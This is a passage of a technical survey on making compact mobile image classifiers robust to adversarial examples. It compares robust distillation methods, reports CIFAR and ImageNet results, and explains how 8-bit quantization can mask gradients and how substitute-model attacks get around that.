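*DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller gains from another variant, which combines the teacher's outputs on clean and attacked images into one soft label. The ResNet-18 student reached 47.75% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.63% for adversarial training and 45.78% for ARD. The teacher was a ResNet-56, which has only about 0.85 million parameters in its standard CIFAR-10 form. If Zou and colleagues used that form, the teacher was much smaller than the student, and the result provides little evidence about transferring robustness from a large network.

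### Stronger teachers can give weaker students

Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students from six teachers of increasing size. The students' robustness rose with teacher size up to WideResNet-34-10 and then fell. They called this effect robust saturation and attributed it to large teachers being too complex for a small student to imitate.

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tested this explanation with 15 teachers from RobustBench and six distillation methods. They compared the average AutoAttack accuracy of each teacher's ResNet-18 students with 46.46%, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. A teacher counts as effective if its students average more than three points above this baseline, and as ineffective if they average more than three points below it. Three teachers were effective, three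 were ineffective and nine fell in between. The table shows seven of them:

| Teacher and year | Parameters | Teacher's robust accuracy | Students' average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 366 million | 73.71% | 43.17% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.20% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2021 | 36 million | 63.38% | 42.05% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2019 | 36 million | 59.53% | 48.50% |
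| PreActResNet-18, 2021 | 13 million | 58.50% | 46.72% |
| WideResNet-34-10, 2021 | 46 million | 56.94% | 51.87% |
| ResNet-18, 2021 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.37% |

The best teacher was the second least robust of the 15. The most robust, Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16, produced students that averaged three points worse than the TRADES baseline.

Teacher size does not explain the pattern. The two WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same architecture, but their students differ by more than six points. The ResNet-18 in the last row was a poor teacher even though it shares the student's architecture.

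### Transferable adversarial samples

The explanation that Lee and Chung propose is that some teachers hardly react to attacks on the student. Let δ_S be the perturbation that an attack finds for the student, and δ_T the one that it finds for the teacher. They call a training image a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

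When an image is perturbed to attack the student, the teacher's output on it is closer to the output that an attack on the teacher would produce than to the teacher's output on the clean image.

With two classes, a teacher might give the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.60 under its own attack. If the student's perturbation lowers the teacher's probability to 0.70, the divergence of the teacher's output is 0.32 from its clean output and 0.02 from its output under its own attack, so the image is transferable. If the perturbation lowers the probability only to 0.92, the divergences are 0.01 and 0.26, and the image is not transferable.

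In the second case, the teacher remains almost certain of the correct class, so its output on the attacked image is close to a hard label and the student loses much of the benefit of soft labels. With the WideResNet-34-10 teacher, 98% of training images were transferable, compared with 20% with the WideResNet-94-16. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between the share of transferable images and the students' average robust accuracy is 0.94, calculated from the published figures. The correlation with the teacher's own robust accuracy is −0.33.

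The share of transferable images depends on the student as well as the teacher, so a low share could be a result of failed distillation rather than its cause. An experiment with the WideResNet-94-16 gives some evidence that transferability itself matters. After 90 epochs of normal distillation, Lee and Chung continued training on either the 4,839 transferable images or the other 45,161. The student trained on the much smaller transferable set reached 44.00% robust accuracy, slightly higher than the 43.05% reached with the other images. Training on all the images gave 44.42%.

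Robust overfitting accounts for much of the damage. With RSLAD, students of the WideResNet-94-16 lost 5.4 points of PGD accuracy between their best checkpoint and the end of training, while students of the WideResNet-34-10 lost only 0.15. Stopping the student's training early might therefore preserve robustness in many students whose teachers appear ineffective. Stopping the teacher's training early can also help. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) found that students were most robust when their teacher's training had stopped at an intermediate point.

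Lee and Chung's remedy, SAAD, weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread over several classes, so images that the teacher classifies confidently count less. With WideResNet-94-16 as the teacher, SAAD raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 44.94% with IGDM to 50.34%, and MobileNetV2's from 43.57% to 49.88%. SAAD also averages the student's weights over the second half of training, which may account for some of the gain. Choosing a better teacher, WideResNet-34-10, helped more, giving ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 53.45% with IGDM alone.

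### Refining the teacher with the student

Li and colleagues' method, CARD, uses the student to improve the teacher. It first distils a student in the usual way and freezes its weights. It then trains the teacher for 20 epochs using the student's outputs as labels. For clean images, it first perturbs the student's input to lower the student's loss, which makes the student's output more likely to be correct. For attacked images, it finds the perturbation that moves the teacher's output furthest from the student's clean output, and trains the teacher to reduce the difference. Finally, it uses the improved teacher to train the same student for another 30 epochs.

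A weaker student could pass its mistakes on to the teacher, so Li and colleagues proved a condition under which the teacher matches the student's correct answers. Let m be the student's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class. If m is positive and the divergence KL(S ‖ T) after refinement is below m²/2, the teacher also chooses the correct class. With m = 0.5, for example, the divergence must be below 0.125. The theorem does not guarantee that refinement will bring the divergence below this limit.

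The measured gains in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 are small:

| Student | Teacher | AdaAD, before and after CARD | AdaAD with IGDM, before and after CARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | 51.90% → 52.26% | 52.75% → 52.92% |
| ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.02% → 52.22% | 52.65% → 53.10% |
| MobileNetV2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 49.57% → 50.36% | 50.20% → 50.69% |
| MobileNetV2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 49.95% → 50.02% | 50.34% → 50.37% |

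The average gain is about 0.3 points. In Lee and Chung's experiments, repeated runs of the same method typically varied by 0.1 to 0.5 points, so some of these gains could be due to chance. Part of the improvement comes from the additional training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, 30 more epochs with the original teacher raised MobileNetV2 from 25.55% to 26.15%, compared with 26.40% when the teacher was refined first.

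### Training many student sizes at once

Developers normally have to repeat distillation for each new student, which takes a lot of computation if they support many kinds of phone. Mousavi and colleagues avoid this in ProARD, their shared-weight network, by using its largest version as the teacher. They first train this version with TRADES, then use the RSLAD loss to train the smaller versions inside it.

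When the team picked smaller versions at random from the start of training, most were far less accurate and less robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. ProARD instead trains in stages, first varying only the width of the layers (or the filter size, in the MobileNet version), then also the depth, and finally the width inside each block. Compared with random selection, this raised accuracy by 13% and robustness by 14%. ProARD's main benefit is reducing the computation needed to train networks for many devices, by a factor of 60 according to Mousavi and colleagues. The comparison with random selection doesn't show whether each student is as robust as one distilled separately.

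### How much of the teacher's advantage a student recovers

The gap between the teacher and the same student without distillation gives a scale for these gains. For the WideResNet-34-10 teacher with 54.33% robust accuracy, the figures in Li and colleagues' comparison give these results:

| Student and method | Gain over PGD training | Share of gap recovered | Gain over ST | Share of gap recovered |
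|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, RSLAD | 3.5 points | 55% | 1.5 points | 34% |
| ResNet-18, AdaAD with IGDM | 4.6 points | 73% | 2.6 points | 61% |
| MobileNetV2, RSLAD | 5.2 points | 56% | 3.2 points | 44% |
| MobileNetV2, AdaAD with IGDM | 5.2 points | 57% | 3.2 points | 45% |

The gain over ST is the fairer measure because the teacher was trained with the same recipe. By this measure, good distillation methods add 1.5 to 3.2 points at a fixed network size and recover about a third to three fifths of the teacher's advantage.

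Students recover a much smaller share of the robustness gap when the teacher is among the strongest. WideResNet-94-16 is 27 points more robust than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, and even SAAD recovers only 3.9 of those points, or 14%. Harder datasets can leave more room for improvement. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Lee and Chung raised the robust accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 from 13.33% with TRADES to 22.52% with IGDM. Clean accuracy also rose by 15 points, so the teacher improved the student's classification in general, not only its resistance to attack.

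The gains from distillation are consistent with the law of robustness. The law limits what a network of a given size can do, and distillation only helps training get closer to that limit. For example, ARD raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 44.46% to 51.21% with another ResNet-18 as the teacher, so extra capacity in the teacher cannot explain the improvement. The baseline was weak, however, since MobileNetV2 reached 46.90% with the same adversarial training.

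The distilled students have not reached the limit for their size either. The best of Lee and Chung's 90 ResNet-18 students had 53.45% robust accuracy, while a ResNet-18 used as one of the teachers had 55.54%. PreActResNet-18, a slightly different version, had 58.50%. Both of those networks were trained on synthetic images, while the students were trained on only the 50,000 real ones. At this size, using more training data has so far produced more robust networks than using a better teacher.

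## What robust accuracy compact mobile classifiers reach

On CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, published compact classifiers reach between about 41% and 59% robust accuracy, and much of that variation comes from differences in training data and method. The best large network reaches about 74%. Compact networks also tend to lose more clean accuracy than large ones. The 8-bit arithmetic common on phones and microcontrollers can make a model look more robust than it is.

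### Results by network and dataset

The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 rows come from Li and colleagues, except SAAD-C, which comes from Lee and Chung. SAAD-C is a version of their SAAD method that also distils clean images, mainly those on which the teacher stays confident under attack. Gowal and colleagues published the PreActResNet-18 in 2021, and the WideResNet is Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network.

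| Network | Parameters | Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.30 million | PGD training | 79.99% | 45.11% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.30 million | RSLAD | 82.65% | 50.49% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.30 million | AdaAD with IGDM and CARD | 79.71% | 50.69% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.30 million | SAAD-C | 85.16% | 49.34% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 million | PGD training | 82.50% | 48.04% |
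| ResNet-18 | 11.17 million | AdaAD with IGDM and CARD | 84.06% | 53.10% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 12.55 million | Adversarial training with synthetic images | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | Adversarial training with synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

When trained with the same recipe, ResNet-18 is usually one to three points more robust than MobileNetV2, which has a fifth as many parameters. Results for the same model can differ by more than that between studies. Li and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 48.04%, whereas Lee and Chung's scored 40.85% with the same dataset and budget. A gap of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence about capacity.

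The PreActResNet-18 exceeds the best distilled ResNet-18 in the table by 5.4 points in robust accuracy and 3.3 points in clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is still 15 points below that of the WideResNet, which has 29 times as many parameters and was trained on better synthetic images.

Robust accuracy is much lower on datasets with more classes:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Parameters | Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
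|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MobileNetV2 | 2.4 million | PGD training | 56.00% | 23.25% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MobileNetV2 | 2.4 million | AdaAD with IGDM and CARD | 57.14% | 27.74% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 11 million | PGD training | 57.52% | 24.68% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 11 million | AdaAD with IGDM and CARD | 58.62% | 29.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8/255 | PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | SAAD | 57.16% | 23.42% |
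| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | PGD training | 52.92% | 25.32% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-S with a convolutional stem | 22.8 million | Adversarial training | 73.4% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-B | 87.8 million | Adversarial training | 79.1% | 53.1% |

RobustBench lists the ImageNet ResNet-18. The two transformers' results come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which used a sample of 1,000 images, so sampling error alone could change those results by about three points. The small transformer has twice as many parameters as the ResNet-18 and nearly twice its robust accuracy, but size probably explains only part of the difference. In *EasyRobust* (2025), the least robust ImageNet network was VGG13, an early design with about 133 million parameters. It scored 49.14% on clean images and 23.08% under AutoAttack, slightly below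 the much smaller ResNet-18.

Results for mobile networks on ImageNet are weaker still. Peng and colleagues' MobileNetV2 reached 21.89% accuracy under PGD, though longer training might improve this.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Zou and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 with and without attacks, which directly measures the clean accuracy lost. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, did the same for networks small enough for microcontrollers. They used a ResNet-8 for CIFAR-10 and networks of depthwise separable layers for two other tasks, detecting whether a person is in a 96 × 96 image (Visual Wake Words) and identifying four classes of plant disease (the coffee dataset).

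| Network and task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.49% | 81.33% | 12.2 points |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.01% | 58.59% | 16.4 points |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 88.30% | 82.17% | 6.1 points |
| Separable network, Visual Wake Words | 91.30% | 78.72% | 12.6 points |
| Separable network, coffee | 97.00% | 95.87% | 1.1 points |

The two studies used different training recipes, so the ResNet-8's smaller drop in accuracy doesn't show that tiny networks lose less. The drop on Visual Wake Words is the most serious. Guessing gets about 50% on a two-class task, so adversarial training removed almost a third of the network's advantage over guessing.

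Ordinary training gives MobileNetV2 over 93% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD training lowers that by at least 13 points, and SAAD-C by about eight. An ordinary ResNet-18 scores 93.02% in Bunzel's reference list, nine points more than the best distilled ResNet-18 in the first table. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 scores 69.76%, about 17 points more than the robust one.

Large networks lose less clean accuracy when trained for robustness. A conventionally trained WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96% on CIFAR-10, only 2.3 points above the robust WideResNet-94-16. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with conventionally trained models of exactly the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 points.

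### How 8-bit rounding hides gradients

An 8-bit network stores each weight or activation as one of 256 levels. If the levels are 0.02 apart, activations of 0.501 and 0.507 both round to 0.50, so a perturbation that moves one to the other has no effect. An activation of 0.513 rounds to 0.52, so a perturbation from 0.507 to 0.513 changes the rounded value by 0.02, more than three times the original change. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) explains that the slope of the rounded activation is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps. PGD then has no gradient to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist.

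Attacks that estimate gradients by making small changes to the input have the same problem. Costa and Pinto estimated gradients for their ResNet-8 this way and found that 70% of the entries were zero in the 32-bit network and 88% in the 8-bit one.

Their attacks on ordinarily trained versions of this network show how misleading the result can be. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| Attack | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
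|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (ℓ∞), run on each network separately | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Square Attack (ℓ∞), examples made on the 32-bit network | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| AutoAttack, examples made on the 32-bit network | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |

The 8-bit network looks very robust when attacked directly, but adversarial examples made on the 32-bit version and transferred to it reduce its accuracy to 29.9%, or to 9.8% if they are made with AutoAttack. The rounding also hinders Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so avoiding gradients isn't enough to get around it.

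Costa and Pinto conclude that rounding moves inputs further from the decision boundary. They rely partly on results from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer. The 32-bit network classified 6.6% of the DeepFool examples correctly, and the 8-bit network classified 78.4% correctly. But DeepFool stops just past the 32-bit network's boundary, so even a slight shift in the boundary can undo the attack. The AutoAttack result suggests that any real gain in robustness is small.

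Rounding activations matters more than rounding weights. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found signs of hidden gradients when both were rounded, but no apparent robustness when only the weights were. The activation function also matters. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) tested adversarially trained 2-bit networks. A network with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, kept 71.03% accuracy under white-box attack but only 61.57% under black-box attack. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that one without them can, so this order shows that the white-box attack failed. With ReLU6, which is ReLU capped at 6, the accuracies were in the expected order, at 48.90% under white-box attack and 59.44% under black-box attack.

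### Attacks adapted to rounded networks

An attacker can get around the step-like function of a quantized network by attacking a smooth copy of it. Huckelberry and colleagues assumed that the attacker could feed images to a microcontroller and see only the predicted class. They sent 50,000 images to an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network and trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on its predictions. The copy agreed with the original on about 83% of images. PGD examples generated on the copy, with perturbations of up to 8/255, reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. Collecting the predictions took between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip.

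Huckelberry and colleagues describe the attack as specific to quantized networks, but it worked almost as well on the 32-bit version, whose accuracy fell from 84.8% to 40.2%. Two other attacks, ZOO and Square Attack, rely on the network's confidence scores and did much worse on the 8-bit version. Two more that see only the predicted class lowered the accuracy of both versions about equally, but needed thousands of queries per image. Both networks had ordinary training, so the 38% accuracy left on the 8-bit version reflects the limits of attacking through a copied model. An attacker with the real weights could lower it further.

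An attacker who has the weights needs no such copy. A simulated 8-bit network can round in the forward pass and treat rounding as if it had slope 1 in the backward pass, which gives PGD a usable direction. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) applied this method, called the straight-through gradient, to small networks that classify brain signals. At a fixed budget, the 32-bit EEGNet kept 22.83% accuracy under PGD and the 8-bit version kept 22.57%. Examples made on one version worked almost equally well on the other. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running networks outside data centres, the real 8-bit EEGNet matched the simulation on 97.8% of attacked inputs.

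Rounding a network to 8 bits barely changes its robustness when the attack works properly, and the same seems to hold after adversarial training. Rounding Costa and Pinto's adversarially trained ResNet-8 to 8 bits lowered its clean accuracy from 82.17% to 81.76%, and every defence that protected a 32-bit network also protected its 8-bit version. Developers can therefore run AutoAttack on the 32-bit model and test the resulting examples on the phone's 8-bit version. The lower of the two versions' accuracies under any attack is the safer figure to report.

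Rounding doesn't always make a network faster, either. On the Jetson, 8-bit execution cut the running time of one of Rehman and Shafique's networks by 26% but doubled EEGNet's, because some of EEGNet's layers stayed in 32-bit arithmetic, so data had to be converted back and forth.

### Reducing the perturbation budget

Reducing the perturbation budget cannot lower a fixed network's robust accuracy, because a smaller budget allows fewer perturbations. It also makes training easier, since halving the budget lets the network's function be twice as steep for the same margin.

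Bunzel's averages for CIFAR-10 show a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with a loss of 7.9 points in clean accuracy. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is usually easier, mean robust accuracy is 76.36% and the loss is 4.0 points. The two averages cover different models, many of them large, so they are only a rough guide for a compact network.

Testing with a smaller perturbation budget makes sense when a person would notice larger changes or image compression would destroy them. Otherwise it raises the reported robust accuracy without making the phone safer, because a real attacker doesn't have to stay within the budget.

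### Reducing the number of classes

With fewer classes, an attacker has fewer wrong answers to aim for. Suppose an app only needs to distinguish animals from vehicles. Mapping a ten-class network's predictions onto these two groups can't lower its robust accuracy, because any prediction that was right before is still right. An attack that changes the prediction from cat to dog no longer counts as a success. A network trained directly on the two groups doesn't need capacity to tell cats from dogs, so it can use more of it to separate animals from vehicles.

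CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are useful to compare because they have the same image size and number of training images, but CIFAR-10 has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has 100. Li and colleagues' PGD-trained MobileNetV2 scored 45.11% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 23.25% on CIFAR-100. These scores are 56% and 42% of its clean accuracy on the respective datasets. Part of the difference arises because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

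Having only two classes does not by itself protect a classifier. Huckelberry and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by at most 12.7 points on Visual Wake Words, compared with 47.3 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the smaller drop to the task's simpler decision boundary, but their copied model was also much less accurate on this task. Costa and Pinto attacked the 8-bit version of a similar network with AutoAttack examples generated on its 32-bit version, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 2.2%.

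### Reducing the resolution

Halving an image's height and width leaves a quarter as many values for an attacker to change. If the phone does this by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels, a perturbation that raises two pixels and lowers the other two by the same amount disappears, while one that raises or lowers all four by the same amount keeps its full strength. Averaging therefore removes fine patterns but not coarse ones, and an attacker who knows about it can include it in the gradient calculation.

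In theory, fewer input values should make a network more robust. Costa and Pinto cite a geometric model by Gorsline and colleagues in which the average distance to the decision boundary grows as the input dimension falls. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem, cutting the number of dimensions to a quarter halves the number of training examples needed for robustness. But shrinking real photographs removes detail, which lowers clean accuracy. Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet doesn't show which effect is larger for a compact network, because the classes and budgets also differ.

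A more certain benefit of lower resolution is that it reduces computation. Halving the input's height and width cuts a convolutional network's multiply-adds to about a quarter, and a developer can use the saved computation for extra early layers, which add few parameters.

### Adding training data

Training on more images doesn't make the finished model larger or slower. It helps mainly by reducing robust overfitting. For PreActResNet-18, a hundredfold increase in synthetic images raised robust accuracy by two percentage points.

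Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that a WideResNet with 3 million parameters would reach roughly 56% accuracy under PGD with 10 million good synthetic images, 62% with 100 million and 65% with a billion. These figures are probably too high, because the formula tends to overestimate the accuracy of small networks trained on a lot of data.

### A worked choice for 3 million parameters

Suppose a developer needs a ten-class model for 32 × 32 images, with about 3 million parameters and at least 85% clean accuracy. Widening every layer of MobileNetV2 by about 15% would increase its size from 2.30 million to 3 million parameters. Judging by Huang and colleagues' scaled WideResNets, this would add roughly half a percentage point of robust accuracy, so the published MobileNetV2 results are a fair guide to how robust the larger model would be.

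At 8/255, SAAD-C is the only method in the first table that raises MobileNetV2's clean accuracy above 85%. Its robust accuracy is 49.34%, which is 1.4 points below the best in the table, but its clean accuracy is 5.5 points higher than that model's. Meeting the 85% floor therefore sacrifices little robustness. Lee and Chung did not train their student networks on synthetic images, so adding them is the sensible next step. None of the compact networks in the table would meet a 90% floor at 8/255, so a developer who needed that would have to merge classes or accept a smaller ε.

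The developer should also check that robustness is worth its cost. Let q be the share of inputs that are under attack. An ordinary MobileNetV2 classifies about 93% of clean images and almost no attacked ones correctly, so the robust model is right more often only if

$$85.16\,(1-q)+49.34\,q\;>\;93\,(1-q)$$

which requires q to be above 13.7%. Few apps face that many attacks. But successful attacks may do more harm than ordinary mistakes. If one costs 100 times as much, the robust model is the better choice once about one input in 630 is under attack.

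### Signs of too little capacity

The clearest sign of underfitting during training is an error on attacked training images that stops falling while still high, with a similar error on attacked held-out images. If the training error is low and the held-out error is high, the network is overfitting, and more data or early stopping will help more than a larger network. A loss stuck near the natural logarithm of the number of classes, 2.30 for ten classes, suggests the network has learned almost nothing.

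Predictions may also gather in a few classes. To measure this, count the share q_c of predictions that go to each class c and compute

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_c q_c\ln q_c\Big)$$

On a balanced test set with ten classes, the result should be close to 10. If half the predictions go to one class and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the result is 6. If every prediction is the same class, it is 1.

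A network can have relatively high robust accuracy even when it classifies poorly. When Rehman and Shafique removed 70% of EEGNet's weights, its clean accuracy on a four-class task fell from 57.39% to 25.96%, close to chance. Its accuracy under PGD was 24.01%, the highest of the six versions they tested, because it had little accuracy left to lose. Rehman and Shafique treat this result as a failure of compression.

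A third check is to train briefly at several budgets, such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Clean accuracy normally falls somewhat as the budget grows. If it drops sharply on the training images, the network is probably becoming robust at the expense of classifying ordinary images, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 at 16/255.

Poor training can also cause all of these symptoms. Two further runs help to separate the causes. The first uses the same recipe to train a network twice as wide. If the error on attacked training images is much lower, this suggests that size was the limit. The second keeps the original network but raises the budget gradually. If the symptoms disappear, the network had enough capacity.

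### What partial robustness is worth against an offline attacker

An attacker with the model file can test any number of images on their own computer, where nobody sees the failures, and use only those that work. A robust accuracy of 49% offers little protection if the attacker can choose the starting image. If each image independently resists attack with probability r, the chance that at least one of k images works is 1 − r^k. For five images, this is 97% with r = 0.49, and still 78% against the WideResNet-94-16, with r = 0.74.

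The attacker can also spread the effort over many phones that run the same model. Huckelberry and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a licence plate that would hide the car from parking-fee detectors. They tested only digital images, so they haven't shown that such a sticker works.

Attackers also don't have to stay within the perturbation budget. Lee and Chung tested a ResNet-18 with 50.35% AutoAttack accuracy against six attack types not used in its training, including larger perturbations and changes not bounded by any norm. Its accuracy across the six averaged 27.19%.

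Partial robustness is more useful when the attacker must alter one particular image, such as a photograph that a platform has already blocked. Attacks within the perturbation budget would fail on about half of such images if the compact classifier was adversarially trained, but on almost none if it had only ordinary training. Partial robustness also helps when the attacker needs a specific wrong answer. Zou and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 49.68% accuracy under untargeted PGD and 78.42% under PGD aimed at a chosen class.

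Adversarial training also reduces the advantage an attacker gains from having the model's weights. The ResNet-18 with 50.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, which uses the weights, kept 55.47% under RayS, which uses only the predicted class and up to 40,000 queries. The advantage can be far larger with ordinary training, as Zhou and colleagues found when they converted models from Android apps.

Robust training can force an attacker to make larger changes to an image. Costa and Pinto report that on Visual Wake Words, it raised the average Euclidean perturbation DeepFool needed from 0.22 to 2.88. Spread evenly over a 96 × 96 colour image, that is a rise from about 0.3 to 4.4 brightness levels per colour value. DeepFool doesn't always find the smallest perturbation, so the true increase may be smaller.
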